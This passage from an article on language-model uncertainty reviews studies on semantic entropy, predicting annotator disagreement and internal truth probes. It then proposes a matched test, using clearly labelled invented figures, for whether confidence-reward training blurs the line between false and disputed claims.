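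| Questions in the test | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Best of the 16 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Several right answers | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All three kinds | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

These figures are averages over five models that differed widely. For the smallest Llama model, semantic entropy worked slightly better on questions with several right answers than on single-answer questions (0.64 against 0.61). Stated confidence varied the most between models, scoring 0.86 on single-answer questions for GPT-4.1 but only 0.43 for the smallest Llama.

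The two complications moved the scores in opposite directions. Having several valid answers made the models look less certain even when they were right. Uncertainty was lower on questions that left out a detail than on questions the model got wrong, as the plots for Gemma-3-12b show. A model often uses the same reading of an unclear question each time, so its sampled answers agree and each has a high probability.

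The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the unclear questions, and three of the five never asked. This is weak evidence that they failed to notice the questions were unclear, because the researchers had told them to give only the answer, in one sentence.

A model could likewise pick one side of a contested question and repeat it, and its consistent answers would then hide the dispute. The experiment doesn't test this because it uses unclear questions, and people agree on the answer to an unclear question once someone fills in the missing detail.

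### Predicting how people will split

A more direct approach is to ask the model what share of people would give each label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They showed each model the annotators' guidelines, told it to consider possible disagreement, and asked what proportion of annotators would label the item positive.

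The researchers compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which derive from training on checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and the study covered 60 combinations of size, reasoning method and prompt. For each dataset, the researchers selected 200 items on which between a third and half of the annotators held the minority view. In 50 matched comparisons on these items, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the annotators' split only 18% of the time. Longer reasoning rarely produced a significant improvement.

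The researchers also read 40 responses from cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the guideline and treated it as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model took into account people's different backgrounds.

The 18% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can do well on this test by answering near 50% for everything, whether or not it recognises which items divide people. The human share on these items always lies between one third and two thirds, so answering 50% every time would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. Without worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were off by 22 to 26 points on average, depending on the dataset. Ordinary models were off by 19 to 24 points when they reasoned step by step and by 22 to 29 when they didn't. All three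 groups did worse on average than a constant answer of 50% would have.

A second measure does require the model to recognise divisive items. Ni and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 items per dataset and checked whether models predicted a wider spread of opinion on items where the actual spread was wider. The reasoning models won 40% of their comparisons on this measure, which is not a statistically significant difference. The average correlation between predicted and actual spread was between about 0.1 and 0.4 for all three groups of models, so none of the groups did well.

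It's also uncertain how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. Four of the five reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, and only the largest was itself trained with reinforcement learning. None was trained with a reward for stated confidence.

Training on people's labels worked better on most of the datasets. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a much smaller model, to predict annotator shares with squared error, which amounts to using soft labels with the Brier score. On the divisive chatbot preferences, its predictions were off by 9 points on average, compared with 18 for the best large model. On divisive hate speech, it did worse than the best large model, with an error of 25 points compared with 17.

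Ni and colleagues describe calibration and predicting disagreement as "orthogonal abilities". In their example, 60% of people choose one label and the model gives that label with 100% confidence. The model misses the disagreement, but its calibration error is zero because the test counts the majority label as correct. If each test label came from a randomly chosen person instead, the model would be right only 60% of the time and would look badly overconfident. The two abilities are therefore less separate than the example suggests.

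### Ignorance and ambiguity inside the model

A model's internal activity might differ between kinds of uncertainty even when its answers don't. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They wanted to train a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is right, but strong models answer most available training questions correctly, which leaves few wrong answers to train the probe on.

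They therefore deliberately impaired the models' knowledge. One method, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the model while it answers. Another trains the model to unlearn some of its knowledge. They trained a probe on the impaired model and then used it on the original. For comparison, they trained another probe on 1,000 questions labeled as ambiguous or clear, and used its output as a measure of confidence.

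They tested the probes on three models and two sets of hard science questions, taking readings before and after the model answered, which gives 12 settings. Dropout improved the Brier score over that of a probe trained on the unmodified model in 11 settings, and unlearning did so in 10. Training on ambiguity improved it in 8, all except the four that used Phi-4.

Even those eight improvements may not mean that the ambiguity probe identified wrong answers. The models got many of the hard questions wrong, so a probe could improve its Brier score just by lowering its confidence on everything. A better test is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. For readings taken after the answer, this averaged 0.65 with the ordinary probe, 0.63 with dropout and 0.55 with ambiguity training. The ambiguity probe was worse than chance in two of the 12 settings.

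This suggests that the internal signs of an ambiguous question differ from the signs of ignorance, so it may be possible to separate the two. But some of the gap could come from differences in subject and format. The ambiguous questions were open questions from AmbigQA, whereas the dropout probe learned from multiple-choice questions that resembled the test.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) come closer to real disputes in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. Along with AmbigQA and TriviaQA, they used NATCONFQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources. Some of these questions have conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes", while the achievements of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds support "no".

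Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B separated questions labelled ambiguous from the rest better on AmbigQA than on questions with conflicting evidence. On AmbigQA, the probe reading a middle layer scored 0.73 and the one reading the last layer scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. On the questions with conflicting evidence, the probes scored 0.60 and 0.49, and six ordinary uncertainty scores got between 0.50 and 0.57.

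With 100 questions in the validation set, a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.06 at best, so it could easily be due to chance. The signal might be clearer with a larger model or dataset. But the experiment does show that success on ambiguous wording doesn't reliably predict success on conflicting evidence, so developers need to test disputes separately.

### Probes for "true", "false" and "neither"

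Most truthfulness probes learn only from true and false statements, so they can't classify a statement as anything else. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third class in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and "neither" if it does not sufficiently support either.

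Researchers tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. For the third class, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned anything about these places.

Their probe works in several steps.

1. It reads the model's internal activity at every token in the statement. Many earlier probes read only the last token, but "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia".
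2. Three separate classifiers look for signs of "true", "false" and "neither". Training makes them concentrate on the few tokens that carry a signal.
3. A further step combines their scores into three probabilities.
4. A calibration procedure called conformal prediction turns these into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least a chosen fraction of the time. A set with two labels means that the probe is unsure.

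The three-class probe did better than the two-class probes and generalized better to subjects it wasn't trained on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the two-class probes output "neither" too, but these still often confidently labeled invented statements "true" or "false". Asking the models directly was unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

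The internal signals for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites. They scored 1.93 out of a possible 2 on a measure of how many independent directions they span. Exact opposites would score 1 because they lie along a single line.

A probe can detect something that plays no part in the model's output. The researchers checked for this by shifting the model's internal activity along the "true" direction just before it completed a statement, then comparing the effect on the correct completion with the effect on a random completion of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.44 for their probe, 0.16 for a simple two-class probe and 0.41 for another two-class method.

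These results make it plausible that a model can represent more than its stated confidence shows. They don't show that it represents disputes, because "neither" means a lack of support in the model's knowledge. That knowledge may cover a dispute in detail, including the best arguments on each side. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list contested claims among the statements that may lack support, but their test statements include none.

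The definition wouldn't separate the four example claims either. Suppose "enough support" means a probability of at least 0.8, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Claims A to D each have a probability of 0.1, so their negations have 0.9 and all four count as "false". A claim that splits experts evenly would count as "neither", as would claims about the result of a coin toss or the location of Staakess.

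Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a model's internal support for a claim and for its negation need not add up to 1. If so, a model could have strong support for both. This fourth case would better describe a well-known dispute, but their three classes don't include it.

Because the names are invented, the probe might be detecting unfamiliar words rather than missing knowledge. Real but obscure towns would be a harder test, and the researchers suggest using more natural examples in future work.

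### A matched test for false and disputed claims

None of these six studies tested a model trained with a confidence reward. Damani and colleagues trained such models, as did Tan and colleagues, but both groups tested them on questions with accepted answers. Neither line of work shows whether a confidence reward makes a model worse at telling a false claim from a disputed one, and it isn't clear that anyone has tested this directly.

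A developer could test it as follows.

1. Collect false claims that two people have independently checked against reliable sources. Collect disputed claims for which qualified people have published reasons on both sides, and have experts confirm that each dispute is still open. Keep all of these claims out of the training data.
2. Pair each disputed claim with a false claim on the same subject, of similar length and sentence structure.
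3. Ask the model for the probability that each claim is true, and sort the claims into narrow bands, such as 0.05 to 0.10. Compare disputed and false claims only within the same band.
4. In a separate conversation, ask for a verdict of "true", "false", "disputed" or "don't know". In another, ask for a short explanation without a number.
5. Record the model's internal activity as it reads each claim. Train a probe to separate disputed from false claims on some subjects, and test it on others.
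6. Run the same test on the starting model, on a copy trained only for correctness, and on copies trained with majority labels, sampled labels, soft labels and disputed claims removed.

The third step prevents a method from separating disputed claims from false ones by stated confidence alone. If a model gives most disputed claims 0.3 and most false ones 0.01, any method that picks up the stated confidence will separate them, even if the model would also give 0.3 to an obscure factual claim. Some bands may contain only one kind of claim, and the developer should report how many claims are excluded for this reason. Training changes the stated confidences, so the developer must set the bands separately for each copy of the model.

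Even when false and disputed claims are matched on confidence, a probe could separate them by familiarity. A good model gives familiar falsehoods a probability near 0, so the false claims it rates at 0.3 will mostly be ones it knows little about, while the disputes it rates at 0.3 may be famous. To control for familiarity, the developer can also match on how often each subject appears in a large text collection. Adding obscure true claims from the same confidence band also helps, because a probe that detects disputes should not flag them.

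Judges who score a model's explanations may recognise a dispute from the claim itself if they know the subject, so a second group should judge the claims without the explanations. Only the first group's improvement over the second should count in the model's favour. Experts should also check that each side's defenders give the reasons the model attributes to them, because a model can write "experts disagree" even if it has learned nothing about the disagreement.

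The pattern of results would suggest what to do next.

| Result after training | Likely explanation | What the developer could try |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and explanations still separate the claims | Only the confidence number leaves out the difference | Show users the verdict beside the number |
| Only the probe separates them | The model keeps the distinction but doesn't report it | Add "disputed" to the training labels |
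| Nothing separates them, but the starting model did | Training weakened the distinction | Change the labels and train again from the starting model |
| Nothing separated them even before training | The model never learned the distinction well | Train on more disputes with experts' reasons, or give the model sources to read |

### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer tests three versions of a model, each on 100 disputed and 100 false claims with matching stated confidences.

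| Measure (invented figures) | Starting model | Trained on majority labels | Trained on sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims that the model calls disputed | 62 | 18 | 55 |
| False claims that the model calls disputed | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Pairs in which judges pick out the disputed claim, given the explanations | 78 | 61 | 75 |
| The same, without the explanations | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Probe score on new subjects (0.5 is chance) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
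| Score of a classifier that sees only the claim's words | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The starting model calls 62% of disputed claims and 12% of false ones "disputed", a gap of 50 percentage points. After training on majority labels, the gap is 15 points. The standard error of that 35-point fall is about 7 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's explanations also become nearly useless to judges, helping with only three more pairs out of 100, down from 20.

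The probe score has hardly changed and remains well above the score from the claim's words alone. The developer could conclude that the model still represents the difference but that its verdicts no longer reflect it. This would fit the incentives that majority labels create. To test whether the signal still affects the verdict, the developer could shift the model's internal activity along the probe's direction, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did.

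With sampled labels, the gap falls from 50 to 40 points, but the standard error of that fall is about 8 points, so the developer can't tell whether training did any harm. About 290 claims of each kind would be enough to make a 10-point fall twice its standard error.

A "disputed" verdict would also be less useful in practice, where disputes are rarer than in the test. If 50 of every 1,000 such claims from users were disputed, the starting model would label 31 of them as disputed, along with 114 of the false ones, so only about one in five "disputed" verdicts would be right.

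### Confounds

Disputed claims tend to concern ethics, economics and policy, while easily checked falsehoods tend to concern places, dates and names. A probe trained to separate the two could therefore score well just by recognising the topic. Pairing false and disputed claims on the same subject reduces this problem, and testing the probe on new subjects shows whether it can still tell them apart.

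A model could also identify disputed claims from their wording, since words such as "should", "wrong" and "better" are more common in them. The accuracy of the classifier that sees only the claim's words shows how much of the result this could explain. Negating the claims is another check, because the negation of a false claim is true but the negation of a disputed claim is still disputed. A model that recognises a dispute should therefore label both the claim and its negation as disputed, even if it gives the claim a probability of, say, 0.1 and the negation 0.9.

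Political subjects are harder to deal with because developers often train models to be cautious about them. A model may have learned to say "people disagree" whenever a claim sounds political. Suppose that 80% of the disputed claims in a test are political, but only 20% of the false ones are. A model that calls every political claim disputed and every other claim false would show a gap of 60 points, better than the starting model in the invented example, even though it only sorts claims by whether they are political.

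The solution is to include equal numbers of all four combinations.

| | Informed people disagree | Settled and false |
|---|---|---|
| Political subject | "A higher minimum wage costs young people jobs" | "The United States had no federal minimum wage before 1990" |
| Other subject | "One poet composed both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*" | "The *Iliad* takes place during the siege of Carthage" |

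The cautious model's gap would then be zero. The false claims should also include some that many people believe, such as that vaccines cause autism. Otherwise a model could pass by treating any public controversy as a dispute among informed people.

Training can also change how readily a model calls any claim disputed. In the invented example, training on majority labels reduced "disputed" verdicts on false claims from 12 to 3, so some of the change on disputed claims may come from the model using that verdict less often overall. The developer can check by asking the model for the probability that each claim is disputed, then pairing each disputed claim with each false one and counting the pairs in which the disputed claim gets the higher probability. If training lowered all the probabilities but kept their order, that count won't change.
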